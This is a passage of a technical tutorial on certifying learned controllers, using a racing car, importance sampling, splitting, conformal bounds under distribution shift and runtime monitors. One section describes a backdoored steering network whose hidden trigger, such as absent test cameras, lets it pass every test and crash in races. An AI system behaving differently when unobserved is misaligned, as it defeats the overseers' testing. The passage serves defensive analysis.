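This example is a case of a theorem by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They also show the effect in an experiment with two disturbance variables and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve settled on one failure region and gave estimates about 50 percent too low, while its reported relative error was below 5 percent in most settings. It worked well with two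 bell curves, but an analyst studying a black box doesn't know how many to use. In the racing-car search, the bell curves would also settle on the hairpin and miss a separate failure at another corner.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting keeps the declared distribution and breaks a rare failure into more common steps. If the car must come within 0.9 m of the boundary before it can come within 0.8 m, and so on, then

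P(failure) = P(reach 0.9) · P(reach 0.8 | reached 0.9) · … · P(go below 0.5 | reached 0.6).

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels. The analyst starts M runs and saves the complete simulator state whenever one reaches the next level. The next M runs start from those saved states with fresh random disturbances. If S_k of the M runs in stage k reach the next level, the estimate is the product of the fractions S_k/M over all stages.

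If 100 of 1,000 runs succeed at each of five levels, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, from 5,000 partial runs. The same number of ordinary runs would have a 5 percent chance of including a failure. If the runs at each level were independent, the typical error would be about 21 percent. In practice, many runs share an ancestor, which makes the error larger.

The method requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state, and disturbances that continue after the restart. Without these disturbances, all copies of a run would end identically. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency also depends strongly on the choice of levels. If the levels are too far apart, no run reaches the next one.

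Splitting can also miss failure regions. Most of the runs that reach 0.9 m may have drifted wide at the hairpin, so the later stages concentrate on the hairpin. If a rare skid at another corner is much more likely to end in failure, but no saved run contains one, the estimate leaves out those failures. In the experiment by Arief and colleagues, an adaptive version of splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low.

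### Rare-event estimates with a guarantee

One protection is to keep some ordinary runs in the mix. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a fraction α of their runs from a distribution s that targets known failures and the rest from the declared distribution p:

q = α·s + (1 − α)·p.

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). In the example with the sideways push, α = 0.5 leaves about 5,000 ordinary runs, of which about seven fail on the neglected side. Each of these failures has a weight of nearly 2, which brings the estimate close to the true value.

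Because the weights are bounded, Dietrich and colleagues can also prove an upper limit that holds for any finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a true failure probability of about 1.37 percent. With a million runs and a β of one in a million, the limit was 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from ordinary runs and binomial tail inversion.

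The improvement doesn't carry over to very rare failures, because the last term remains even if no run fails. With α = 0.15, establishing a limit of one in a million at 95 percent confidence requires at least ten million runs, whereas the zero-failure bound requires only about three million ordinary runs without a failure. A better inequality could narrow the gap but not reverse it. If the targeted distribution s never reaches an unknown failure region, only the ordinary runs can find it, and importance sampling includes fewer of them.

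Saving runs therefore requires an assumption about where failures can be. Arief and colleagues assume that the failure set is orthogonally monotone: if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, every combination at least as large in each component does too. One safe run then clears a whole box of milder conditions. Their method, Deep-PrAE, works in two stages:

1. It collects runs with any search method and trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. It then adjusts the network's threshold until everything classified as safe lies inside the cleared boxes, so the remaining region contains every failure.
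2. It finds the most likely points in each part of that region by optimisation and draws new samples around all of them. The result estimates the probability of the whole region, which is at least as high as the probability of failure.

A poor network loosens the upper limit but doesn't invalidate it. In the two-variable experiment, Deep-PrAE gave valid upper limits even though its first-stage data came from the cross-entropy search that had missed a region. Deep-PrAE needs a known disturbance distribution with light tails, such as a normal distribution.

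Monotonicity is doubtful for a learned controller. The car might slow down sharply for a very slippery corner and get round safely, but take a moderately slippery one too fast. One such pair of runs would refute the assumption, and a box that the method had marked safe could then contain a failure.

### The limits of testing

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. Civil aviation customarily allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing, at the same confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

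*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes from this kind of arithmetic that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software. It also rejects reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found and fixed so far, because these require too much testing as well. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car does no worse would take about 200 million miles without an accident, or nine years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

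A single failure makes testing take longer. Littlewood and Wright explain that safety-critical software normally has to be repaired after a failure, and study how long the next failure-free test must then be. For a learned controller, repair usually means retraining, so the team has to start collecting evidence again from zero unless it can justify carrying evidence over from the old controller.

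According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its top safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

There are three common replies, and each replaces test runs with an assumption.

Accelerated testing works well in simulation. A thousand processors running in real time can complete three million one-minute runs in about two days, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated car. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs if the analyst knows where all the important failures are.

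**Prior evidence** affects how much a team can learn from clean runs. Suppose the team is 90 percent sure that the failure probability is one in a million, and thinks that otherwise it is one in a thousand. After 3,000 runs without a failure, it can be 99.4 percent sure of the lower figure. If the alternative is one in 100,000 instead, the same runs raise its certainty only from 90 to 90.2 percent. So many clean runs would be unlikely if the failure probability were one in a thousand, but they are likely at either of the lower probabilities, so in the second case nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

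With **redundancy**, a crash requires two controllers to fail in the same run. If each fails in one run in a thousand and their failures are independent, one run in a million ends in a crash. About 3,000 failure-free runs of each controller could then replace three million runs of the pair. But Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. If the second controller fails in 1 percent of the runs in which the first one does, the crash rate is one in 100,000, ten times the rate under independence. Two networks trained in the same simulator could easily share a weakness, such as failing at a floor seam that the simulator leaves out. A braking monitor with a proved envelope is a better backup because its proof doesn't depend on the training data, but the proof's model of the car may leave out the same seam.

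## When the deployed system differs from the sampled one

A limit on the failure rate applies only to new runs that arise in the same way as the test runs. Suppose the racing team has driven 3,000 clean one-minute runs, has its limit of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, and then enters a race. The calculation is still correct, but any of these changes can stop it from applying to the car on the track:

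- The organisers line the cars up near the edge, where few test runs began.
- The team collected its runs in a simulator, and the real tyres grip differently.
- The tyres and steering wear.
- The team retrains the network.
- Other cars share the track and react to this one.
- Somebody who wants a crash picks the starting point or tampers with the LiDAR readings.

Coverage of the box that Huang and colleagues calibrated directly on recorded states fell from 97.7 to 73.8 percent when every run began at a corner of the starting box, and to 83.0 percent when a feedback controller replaced the random inputs.

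### How far a bound can move

Let P be the distribution of the test runs and Q the distribution of the deployed runs. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use an equivalent definition: match runs from P with runs from Q so that as many pairs as possible are identical, and d is the fraction of pairs that still differ. Breaking the safety rule is one such event, so

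Q(violation) ≤ P(violation) + d.

With a limit of 0.1 percent and d = 0.02, the deployed car fails in at most 2.1 percent of runs, which happens if every run that changed is a failure. More test runs barely help, because three million without a failure would only lower the 2.1 percent limit to 2.0001 percent.

The team doesn't need d if it can test the deployed car itself. The zero-failure formula gives the same 2.1 percent limit, with the same confidence, after 142 runs under race conditions without a failure.

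### Why d is hard to bound for whole runs

Two cars can behave almost identically and still have d = 1. Suppose the simulated toy car follows F(e) = 0.9e and the real one follows F(e) = 0.901e. If both start at the same point within 0.6 m of the centre line, they are never more than 2.4 mm apart. But the event "the second offset is exactly 0.9 times the first" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 on the track, so d = 1 and the inequality gives no useful limit.

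Random disturbances allow the two systems to produce identical runs, but small differences add up. If the distributions of the next state differ by at most δ from every state, d can be as large as 1 − (1 − δ)^T after T steps. Guaranteeing that d stays below 0.02 for a one-minute run of 6,000 steps requires a δ of at most about 3.4 in a million. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in continuous time. Two random processes with different noise levels have d = 1 even if their states overlap completely at every moment, because a full recording reveals the noise level.

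Comparing scores instead of whole runs can reduce d and never increases it, by the data-processing inequality. For the two toy cars, comparing margins reduces d to zero, because both cars are furthest from the centre line at the start and so their margins have the same distribution.

A minor change to the system can still shift the scores a lot. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that lowering the reference speed of a simulated drone swarm from 6 to 5.9 shifted the distributions of prediction-error scores by up to an estimated 0.172.

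With the simplest score, pass or fail, d is the difference between the failure probabilities of the sampled and deployed systems, so finding d is as hard as the original problem. A bound on d therefore has to come from runs of the deployed system or from an assumption.

### Reweighting when the density ratio is known

The density ratio w is how many times as likely a run is under Q as under P. If the team knows w, it can bound the failure probability much more tightly than the basic inequality does. In an earlier example, 5 percent of test starts but 20 percent of race-day starts fell in the outer part of the starting box. If nothing else changes, w is 4 for those starts and 0.84 for the rest. The failure probability can then rise at most fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, whereas the basic inequality, with d = 0.15, allows it to reach 15.1 percent.

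Weighted conformal prediction applies the same idea to thresholds. Each calibration run i gets the weight w(xᵢ), where xᵢ is information available before the outcome, such as the starting state. The new run gets the weight w(x) and an infinite score. The analyst divides all the weights by their total and sets the threshold to the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. The guarantee requires the distribution of outcomes given x to be the same before and after the change. This is true if only the starting states change, but not if the system moves to a different floor.

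In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested the method on 192 one-step transitions recorded from a physical robot arm. They kept the prediction model fixed and resampled the transitions so that the calibration data contained mostly small movements and the test data mostly large ones. At the strongest shift, d = 0.637, ordinary 90 percent regions contained only 55.0 percent of outcomes. Weighting with the exact ratio raised coverage to 91.0 percent.

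They also estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and assigns probability h to an input being from deployment, the estimated ratio is h/(1 − h). Coverage with the estimated weights was 90.9 percent. Error in the weights lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the estimated weights represent. That distance was under 1 percent here.

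Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), fell from 500 to 73, and the regions' radius grew from 1.183 to 1.281. Capping the weights at five made them more even but reduced coverage to 83.8 percent. The experiment was an easy case because the classifier received the one feature that defined the shift. With real deployment data, the team would have to guess which features matter.

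For a retrained controller, the ratio for a run is a product over all its steps. Each factor is the probability that the new controller would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old one would. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses such ratios to evaluate one controller from runs of another, and *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses density ratios when several agents interact. The method needs controllers that choose actions at random. A typical steering network always gives the same output for the same input, so the new network usually could not have produced any of the old network's runs.

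Long runs are a problem even with random actions. Chen and colleagues show that if the factors at different steps are independent, the average of w² over a run is the one-step average raised to the power T. A one-step average of 1.001 grows to about 400 over 6,000 steps, so 3,000 sampled runs would be about as informative as seven runs of the deployed system. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids estimating the ratio by capping it in advance, which limits how much the new controller can differ from the old one.

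### Robust conformal prediction

If the team can bound d but doesn't know how the runs will change, it can choose a threshold that works for every distribution within distance d of the test distribution. For total variation, this only requires moving the threshold from the ordinary position, (K + 1)(1 − α), to

(K + 1)(1 − α + d), rounded up.

With 300 runs, α = 5 percent and d = 0.02, the position moves from 286 to 292, so the promised clearance is the ninth-smallest margin instead of the fifteenth-smallest. If d is as large as α, no finite threshold works, however many runs the team collects. Claiming 99.9 percent coverage therefore requires d below 0.001.

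The choice of distance matters most for rare failures. The general method accepts any f-divergence, which is a distance that averages some function of the density ratio. One example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln w over deployed runs. A KL divergence of at most 0.0008 implies that d is at most 0.02, but it is a stronger assumption and gives a lower failure limit. The limit rises from 0.1 percent to 0.25 percent, compared with 2.1 percent when only d is bounded, because making a rare event much more common requires a large increase in KL divergence.

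Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to reachable sets. They enlarged a surrogate model's reachable set as in their later work, but set the error limits with the robust rule. They calibrated on 10,000 simulated runs and then increased the noise to represent deployment. The table shows how many shifted runs stayed within the error limits:

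| System | Change in noise | Shift d | Target | Ordinary limits | Robust limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | Variance × 1.8 | 0.145 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | Variance × 2.2 | 0.240 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator, 2 state variables | Standard deviation 0.10 to 0.138 | 0.209 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The oscillator's reachable sets contained 56.5 percent of runs with ordinary limits and 95.9 percent with robust ones. The quadcopter's sets contained every test run with either kind of limit, because the set computation had already added so much slack.

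Allowing for a shift makes the sets wider. To guarantee 77 percent after a shift of up to 0.225, Hashemi and colleagues had to use limits that hold for 99.5 percent of simulated runs. For a normally distributed error, these limits are 2.3 times as wide as limits that hold for 77 percent. A 77 percent guarantee is also far too low for a safety claim, and a stricter one would have required a smaller shift.

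Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for a temporal-logic rule requiring a simulated F-16 to stay at or above 60 feet. They raised the standard deviation of the altitude noise from 3 to 3.5 feet and allowed for a shift of 0.142. Of the two versions that calibrated the rule's score directly, only the robust one reached the 80 percent target.

In all these tests, the "deployed" system was another simulation. Hashemi and colleagues could estimate d from 300,000 runs because they could generate as many as they liked. The results support the mathematics but don't show that a team can bound the gap between a simulator and a real car.

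### Small displacements and other drivers

A total variation bound works poorly when the real car behaves nearly the same as the simulated one on every run. Aolaritei and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every run to shift slightly and a small fraction of runs to change arbitrarily. Suppose the team can justify that 99 percent of real runs stay within 3 cm of a matching simulated run. The team then tests a stricter rule in the simulator, requiring the car to stay at least 0.53 m from the edge instead of 0.5 m. If 3,000 simulated runs all pass, the real car breaks the 0.5 m rule in at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 percent of runs. This method also gives a useful answer for the two toy cars, where total variation on whole runs gives none.

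When other road users cause the shift, an observable quantity such as traffic density may indicate which conditions apply. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model to produce prediction errors for the current value of that quantity, then add a robust correction for the model's inaccuracy. They estimate its size from a few runs under the same conditions or, if they have none, from runs under similar ones.

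In simulation, a car had to avoid two moving obstacles in ten shifted environments, with a coverage target of 90 percent. When the car planned its whole path at the start, it collided frequently using a method calibrated in a single environment, and sometimes using generated data without the correction. With the correction, the car was almost always safe, and coverage stayed on target in all ten environments.

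Rahaman and colleagues leave it to future work to handle agents that react to the car. Such agents create a circular problem. A more cautious car may lead other drivers to cut in, and recordings made with the old controller won't show this. The team would need runs in which other drivers react to the final controller.

The zonotope sets of Huang and colleagues account for changes in the starting states and controller, apart from the effect of the model's inaccuracy. For a linear system, adding 2ρ to the threshold keeps the guarantee for any start in the box and any controller that respects the input limits, provided that effect never exceeds ρ, measured on the same scale as the threshold. The guarantee would then cover a retrained controller without new runs. But this requires a valid ρ, and Huang and colleagues leave finding one from data to future work.

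### Attackers and rare triggers

The 0.1 percent limit is an average over randomly drawn starting states, so an attacker who knows a state from which the car always crashes can choose it and cause a crash every time. A single chosen start is at distance d = 1 from a continuous distribution, so robust conformal prediction gives no finite threshold. Zhao and colleagues treat a hostile drone in a swarm as a distribution shift, but this works only if the drone's effect stays below the assumed d.

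The basic inequality does help if attacks are rare. If an attacker can interfere with at most one race in fifty, chosen without regard to how the race is going, d is at most 0.02 and the failure limit is 2.1 percent overall, though still 100 percent for the attacked races.

A hidden trigger is harder to find. Suppose somebody has trained the network to steer into the wall when each of its ten averaged LiDAR distances falls within a chosen window containing 5 percent of that distance's normal readings. If the ten distances are independent, a random reading matches with a probability of about one in ten trillion. The chance of a match during a one-minute run of 6,000 readings is below one in a billion, so three million random runs would almost certainly miss the trigger. However, anyone who can place a few boards beside the track may be able to produce the pattern deliberately.

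Falsification may not find the trigger either. If the network behaves normally until all ten distances match, matching nine lowers the margin no more than matching none, so the margin can't guide the search toward the trigger. The trigger could also be a date, a lap count or the absence of the overhead cameras used in testing. A network triggered by the missing cameras would pass every test run and fail in every race. A checksum can show that nobody replaced the weights after testing, but not that they are free of triggers.

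A guarantee against an attacker needs worst-case assumptions in place of a sampling distribution:

- A complete description of what the attacker can choose, including starts, disturbances and changes to sensor readings, with limits on their size.
- Limits on the closed loop's behaviour that hold everywhere in that range. A Lipschitz constant estimated from ordinary runs is not such a limit.
- A proof or exhaustive check that covers the whole range. A grid of tests would be far too large for twelve controller inputs, so in practice this means analysing the weights and having a trustworthy model of the car.

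Geng and colleagues warn that worst-case noise bounds may require strong assumptions, and that a bound picked by hand can't support a formal guarantee. A more practical defence is a braking monitor with a proved envelope, which limits the harm whatever the trigger is. This only works if the attacker can't tamper with the monitor's sensors or brakes.

### Detecting a shift

The team should keep logging after deployment and compare the new runs with the test runs. Several simple checks are useful:

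- Count violations. If the true rate is at most 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 races is up to 9.5 percent, but the chance of two or more is below 0.5 percent.
- Count prediction errors above the calibrated limit. If no more than 5 percent should exceed it, 12 or more in 100 races would happen by chance less than once in 200 times.
- Train a classifier to tell test runs from deployed runs, using equal numbers of each. If its true accuracy on new runs is a, then d is at least 2a − 1, so 60 percent accuracy means a shift of at least 0.2. It should not see timestamps or other irrelevant clues.
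- Keep repeating the reference start from the test programme and watch for a falling margin.

These checks can reveal a shift but can't rule one out. If a new kind of failure affects 2 percent of races, there is a 13 percent chance that it appears in none of the first 100. The classifier gives only a lower bound on d, since a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

### When to collect new runs

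Some changes invalidate the old evidence whatever the checks show. The team should write down before deployment which changes those are, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure to race:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New mix of starts within the tested box | Reweight if the ratio is known and moderate; otherwise collect new runs |
| Starts outside the tested box | Collect runs from the new area |
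| Any change to the weights, the supervisory program or a monitor that can take over | Repeat the whole test on the new version |
| Move from simulator to real car | Drive the real car; use simulated runs only with a justified bound on the gap |
| New tyres, floor or sensors | Collect new runs unless the declared test conditions included them |
| Different opponents, or opponents who have adapted | Record runs with them and the final controller |
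| A possible attacker or untrusted training data | Use worst-case analysis or an independent safety monitor; more random runs are not enough |

When a part wears gradually, the team should state the age up to which its test results apply. For tyres, it could declare a life of 50 hours and draw the tyre age for each test run at random between 0 and 50 hours. A 0.1 percent limit on the failure rate then applies to the average over the tyres' life, and the rate in the last five hours could be ten times as high. If that is too high, the team should test old tyres separately or replace them sooner. Once the tyres pass 50 hours, the limit no longer applies, even if the car still seems to drive well.

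## Predicting violations while the system runs

A predictive monitor checks φ on predicted states to warn when the car is about to hit the wall in the current run. The failure limits and shift checks above can't give this warning because they describe many runs together.

The simplest predictive monitor, common in autonomous driving, computes the time to collision, how long the vehicle would take to become unsafe if it kept its current velocity. This estimate is inaccurate in corners because the car's velocity changes direction. Henzinger and colleagues account for turning with Taylor-based predictive monitoring (TPM), which needs only the last few recorded states and no training runs.

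### From three readings to a prediction

The user chooses a polynomial degree l, a sampling interval τ and a number of steps h to look ahead. After each new reading, TPM does the following for every state variable separately:

1. Keep the latest l + 1 readings, x(0), x(−1), …, x(−l), with x(0) the newest.
2. Estimate the derivatives by backward differences. The first is D₁ = (x(0) − x(−1))/τ. Each higher one is the change in the previous one divided by τ, so D₂ = (x(0) − 2x(−1) + x(−2))/τ².
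3. Put the estimates into a Taylor polynomial, which predicts the variable s seconds ahead: x(0) + D₁·s + D₂·s²/2 + … + D_l·s^l/l!.
4. Evaluate the polynomial at s = τ, 2τ, …, hτ, compute φ for each predicted state, and report the lowest value or the first time φ is negative.

With l = 1, this is the time-to-collision method.

Suppose a car approaches a straight wall, and its last three distances from the track boundary, measured 0.1 s apart, are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7 m. The closing speed was 1 m/s over the first interval and 2 m/s over the second, so the closing speed is growing by 10 m/s every second. At a constant 2 m/s, the car would reach the 0.5 m limit after 0.6 s, the solution of 1.7 − 2s = 0.5. The second-order monitor solves 1.7 − 2s − 5s² = 0.5 and gets about 0.33 s.

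The parabola that passes through all three readings is 1.7 − 2.5s − 5s², and it reaches 0.5 m after exactly 0.3 s. The two curves differ because TPM uses a backward difference as the current speed, when it is actually the average speed over the last interval. For this car, that average equals its speed 0.05 s ago.

The polynomial that Henzinger and colleagues fit doesn't pass through the two earlier readings. Its values at those times are 1.90 and 1.85 m instead of 2.0 and 1.9 m. Their remark that any other fitting method would give the same answer, because only one polynomial of degree l passes through l + 1 points, therefore doesn't apply to it. For a second-order monitor, adding D₂·τ/2 to the speed estimate corrects the error. At the 0.01 s interval of their racing simulations, the same acceleration would cause a speed error of only 0.05 m/s, which becomes a position error of 2.5 cm after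 half a second.

### The error bound

The prediction has two sources of error: the polynomial leaves out higher derivatives, and the derivatives it does use are estimates. For a second-order monitor looking s seconds ahead, the error is at most

B₃·s³/6 + τ·(B₂·s/2 + B₃·s²/2) + terms of order τ²,

where B₂ and B₃ limit the size of the second and third derivatives. The first term covers the missing derivatives, and the second covers the estimates. The published theorem leaves out the factors s and s²/2 in the second term. That makes the bound looser for predictions up to one second ahead, but too small beyond that.

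For a car whose acceleration stays below 10 m/s² and changes by at most 50 m/s² per second, the bound without the τ² terms is 1.6 cm at 0.1 s ahead. At 0.5 s ahead it is 1.13 m, more than twice the clearance the monitor is supposed to protect.

The monitor can't compute this bound from its readings. B₂ and B₃ apply to the next half-second, so they depend on what the unknown controller does next. Tyre grip might justify a value for B₂, but B₃ depends on how abruptly the network can change its steering. The size of the τ² terms isn't stated. The theorem also requires the trajectory to have l + 1 continuous derivatives, but a ReLU network has kinks, so the trajectory generally has fewer. The algorithm still runs in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound.

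### Tests on racing cars and a fighter jet

Henzinger and colleagues compared TPM with time-to-collision on their 70 simulated racing controllers, using about 3.4 million steps of 0.01 s. Of the controllers, 54 followed a planned path and 16 steered towards the widest gap. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor caught, and how often it raised a false alarm when there was nothing to warn about:

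| Controllers and look-ahead | Caught, TPM | Caught, time-to-collision | False alarms, TPM | False alarms, time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Gap-following, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Path-following, 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Gap-following, 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

TPM caught more violations in every case. It also raised more false alarms with the gap-following controllers, and Henzinger and colleagues attribute this to those controllers' less smooth driving. Second-order polynomials gave the best predictions, except that the straight-line version was slightly better for gap-following cars beyond 0.8 s. Each prediction took about 2 milliseconds or less.

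These rates are per step, so even a low rate can produce many errors over a full run. A false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent means about 84 alarms in a safe one-minute run of 6,000 steps. Many of them will come in clusters, but a backup controller that takes over at the first alarm could still interrupt most runs.

The second test used a simulated F-16, modeled with 16 state variables, that had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet. Neither monitor missed a violation when predicting 50 steps (1.65 s) ahead. The published false-alarm rates are 1.1 percent for TPM and 14 percent for time-to-collision, but the published counts give rates of under 0.1 percent and about 1 percent. TPM's rate is lower in both sets of figures.

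Henzinger and colleagues motivate the method with learned controllers, but neither test included one. The racing controllers were designed by hand. The F-16 model comes from *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018), and its manoeuvres follow a hand-written state machine on top of a linear feedback controller. It is therefore not yet known how well TPM works on a neural network that steers abruptly. The gap-following results are the closest available evidence.

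### Noise, contact and sudden switches

Dividing by τ² greatly amplifies measurement noise. If each position reading can be off by 1 mm, D₂ can be off by 4 mm/τ², which is 40 m/s² at 100 readings a second. The predicted position half a second ahead can then be off by about 5 m, or 50 m with the 1 cm cameras in the running example. A straight-line prediction with those cameras is off by at most about 1 m, so it may well be more accurate on real data.

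Sampling faster lowers the error bound but amplifies noise. Slowing to ten readings a second reduces the error caused by 1 cm of noise from 50 m to about 0.6 m, although the polynomial then follows the true motion less closely. Fitting a smooth curve to more than l + 1 readings would also help, but Henzinger and colleagues leave that to future work.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, predict violations from noisy observations instead of exact states. They use simulated runs to learn a model with a finite number of hidden states and an interval for each transition probability. Their monitor reports the highest risk of a violation that any model within those intervals allows, given the sensor readings so far. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than that from a monitor that uses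 the true probabilities. The designer must supply the list of states and possible transitions.

Extrapolation fails at contact for a different reason. The positions recorded before a wheel clips a raised seam contain no information about the impact. Suppose the impact changes the sideways speed by 0.5 m/s. In the next reading, D₂ jumps by up to 50 m/s², and the monitor predicts that the car will be more than 6 m off course in half a second, when the true figure is 25 cm. The false prediction disappears after a step or two, once all the stored readings come from after the impact.

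A controller that switches abruptly causes both kinds of mistake. If it always drives the car straight at the wall and turns away at the last moment, the monitor raises a false alarm on every approach. If it drives parallel to the wall at a distance of 0.7 m and then suddenly steers into it with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², the car crosses the 0.5 m limit after 0.2 s. A monitor that looks half a second ahead can give at most 0.2 s of warning, because the path it extrapolates before the turn runs parallel to the wall.

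### Checking a certificate along the run

Some training methods produce a barrier certificate together with the controller. A monitor can then check the certificate's conditions as well as the system's distance from the unsafe region. A certificate that has been trained but not proved may be wrong in places, and the monitor can detect a violation of its conditions well before the system becomes unsafe.

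*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes two such monitors for systems with unknown dynamics. The paper's barrier B is non-negative on the safe side, the reverse of the sign used earlier, and must satisfy dB/dt + B ≥ 0 wherever it is non-negative. This means that the closer B is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. The first monitor, CertPM, estimates the derivative from the change in B between two readings and raises an alarm if the condition fails or B is negative.

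The second, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could become unsafe or violate the certificate under the worst acceleration within a known limit. According to the text, it warns when this time is below a threshold. The printed rule instead triggers a warning when the time is above the threshold, which must be an error because PredPM would then warn when danger is far away.

Both monitors look at the states of one run. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks every state the system could reach in the near future. The monitor can treat the controller as a black box, but it needs a model of the dynamics and the limits on the control inputs. It uses these to compute a region that must contain the next part of the run, then verifies the certificate in that region.

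Checking only this region avoids the exponential growth of a full grid, because a path across the space needs only about as many points as one axis of the grid.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite docking with another. For a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons, full verification produced no result in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average and flagged 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s look-ahead and 164 with a 20 s look-ahead. A longer look-ahead covers more states, including many that the satellite would never have visited, so the flags indicate flaws in the certificate, not near-collisions.

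Their proof also shows that if the fail-safe needs h seconds and readings come every ε seconds, the monitor must verify h + 2ε seconds ahead. The extra 2ε is needed because each result can arrive up to one interval after its reading and must stay valid until the next result. The guarantee also requires every check to finish within ε, so an average check time of 16 ms isn't enough to establish it.

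### When the certificate holds only on average

For a system with random disturbances, a barrier certificate requires only that the expected value of B doesn't rise. Such a function is called a supermartingale certificate. A single rise in B is therefore not evidence of a fault, since a gust of wind can cause one even if the certificate is valid. The monitor has to detect when rises are too frequent or too large to be due to chance.

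Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, solve this with a betting scheme. The monitor starts each run with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ·(change in B).

If the certificate is valid, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20, and a run with a valid certificate has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, however often the monitor checks.

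B is never negative here, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The stake can be at most 1/B so that a fall in B can't make the wealth negative. Suppose B starts at 0.02 and rises by 10 percent a step. With the largest stake, the wealth also grows by 10 percent a step and passes the alarm threshold of 20 after 32 steps, when B is about 0.42. But if B starts at 0.1, the largest stake doesn't produce an alarm until B reaches 2, and by then the system may already be unsafe.

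Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the stake to recent changes in B and bet nothing while B has been falling. On a system with an invalid certificate, they counted a starting state as flagged if more than 5 percent of runs from it raised an alarm. Adaptive stakes flagged 79 percent of starting states, compared with 24 percent for the largest stake.

An alarm of this kind means the certificate is wrong, not that a crash is near. In one test system, 47 percent of a million runs raised an alarm, although no run became unsafe.

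The evidence can also take a long time to build up. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) apply the same betting idea to a wider range of properties and to monitoring without a time limit. Their best version bases its stake mainly on what happened earlier in nearby states, which helps when the certificate fails in only one region. The table shows its results in 50 runs per setting:

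| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 2,264 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 16 | – |

In the runs in the last row, the certificate condition failed at every step, but by too little to stand out from the noise. At 100 readings a second, a delay of 732 readings is over seven seconds. That is short enough to be useful for a building, which heats up slowly, but can be too long for a racing car, which can hit the wall in half a second.

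### Repairing the controller or the certificate

The states that trigger alarms are also useful training data. Yu and colleagues add them to the training set, retrain both networks and repeat the monitoring. They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others:

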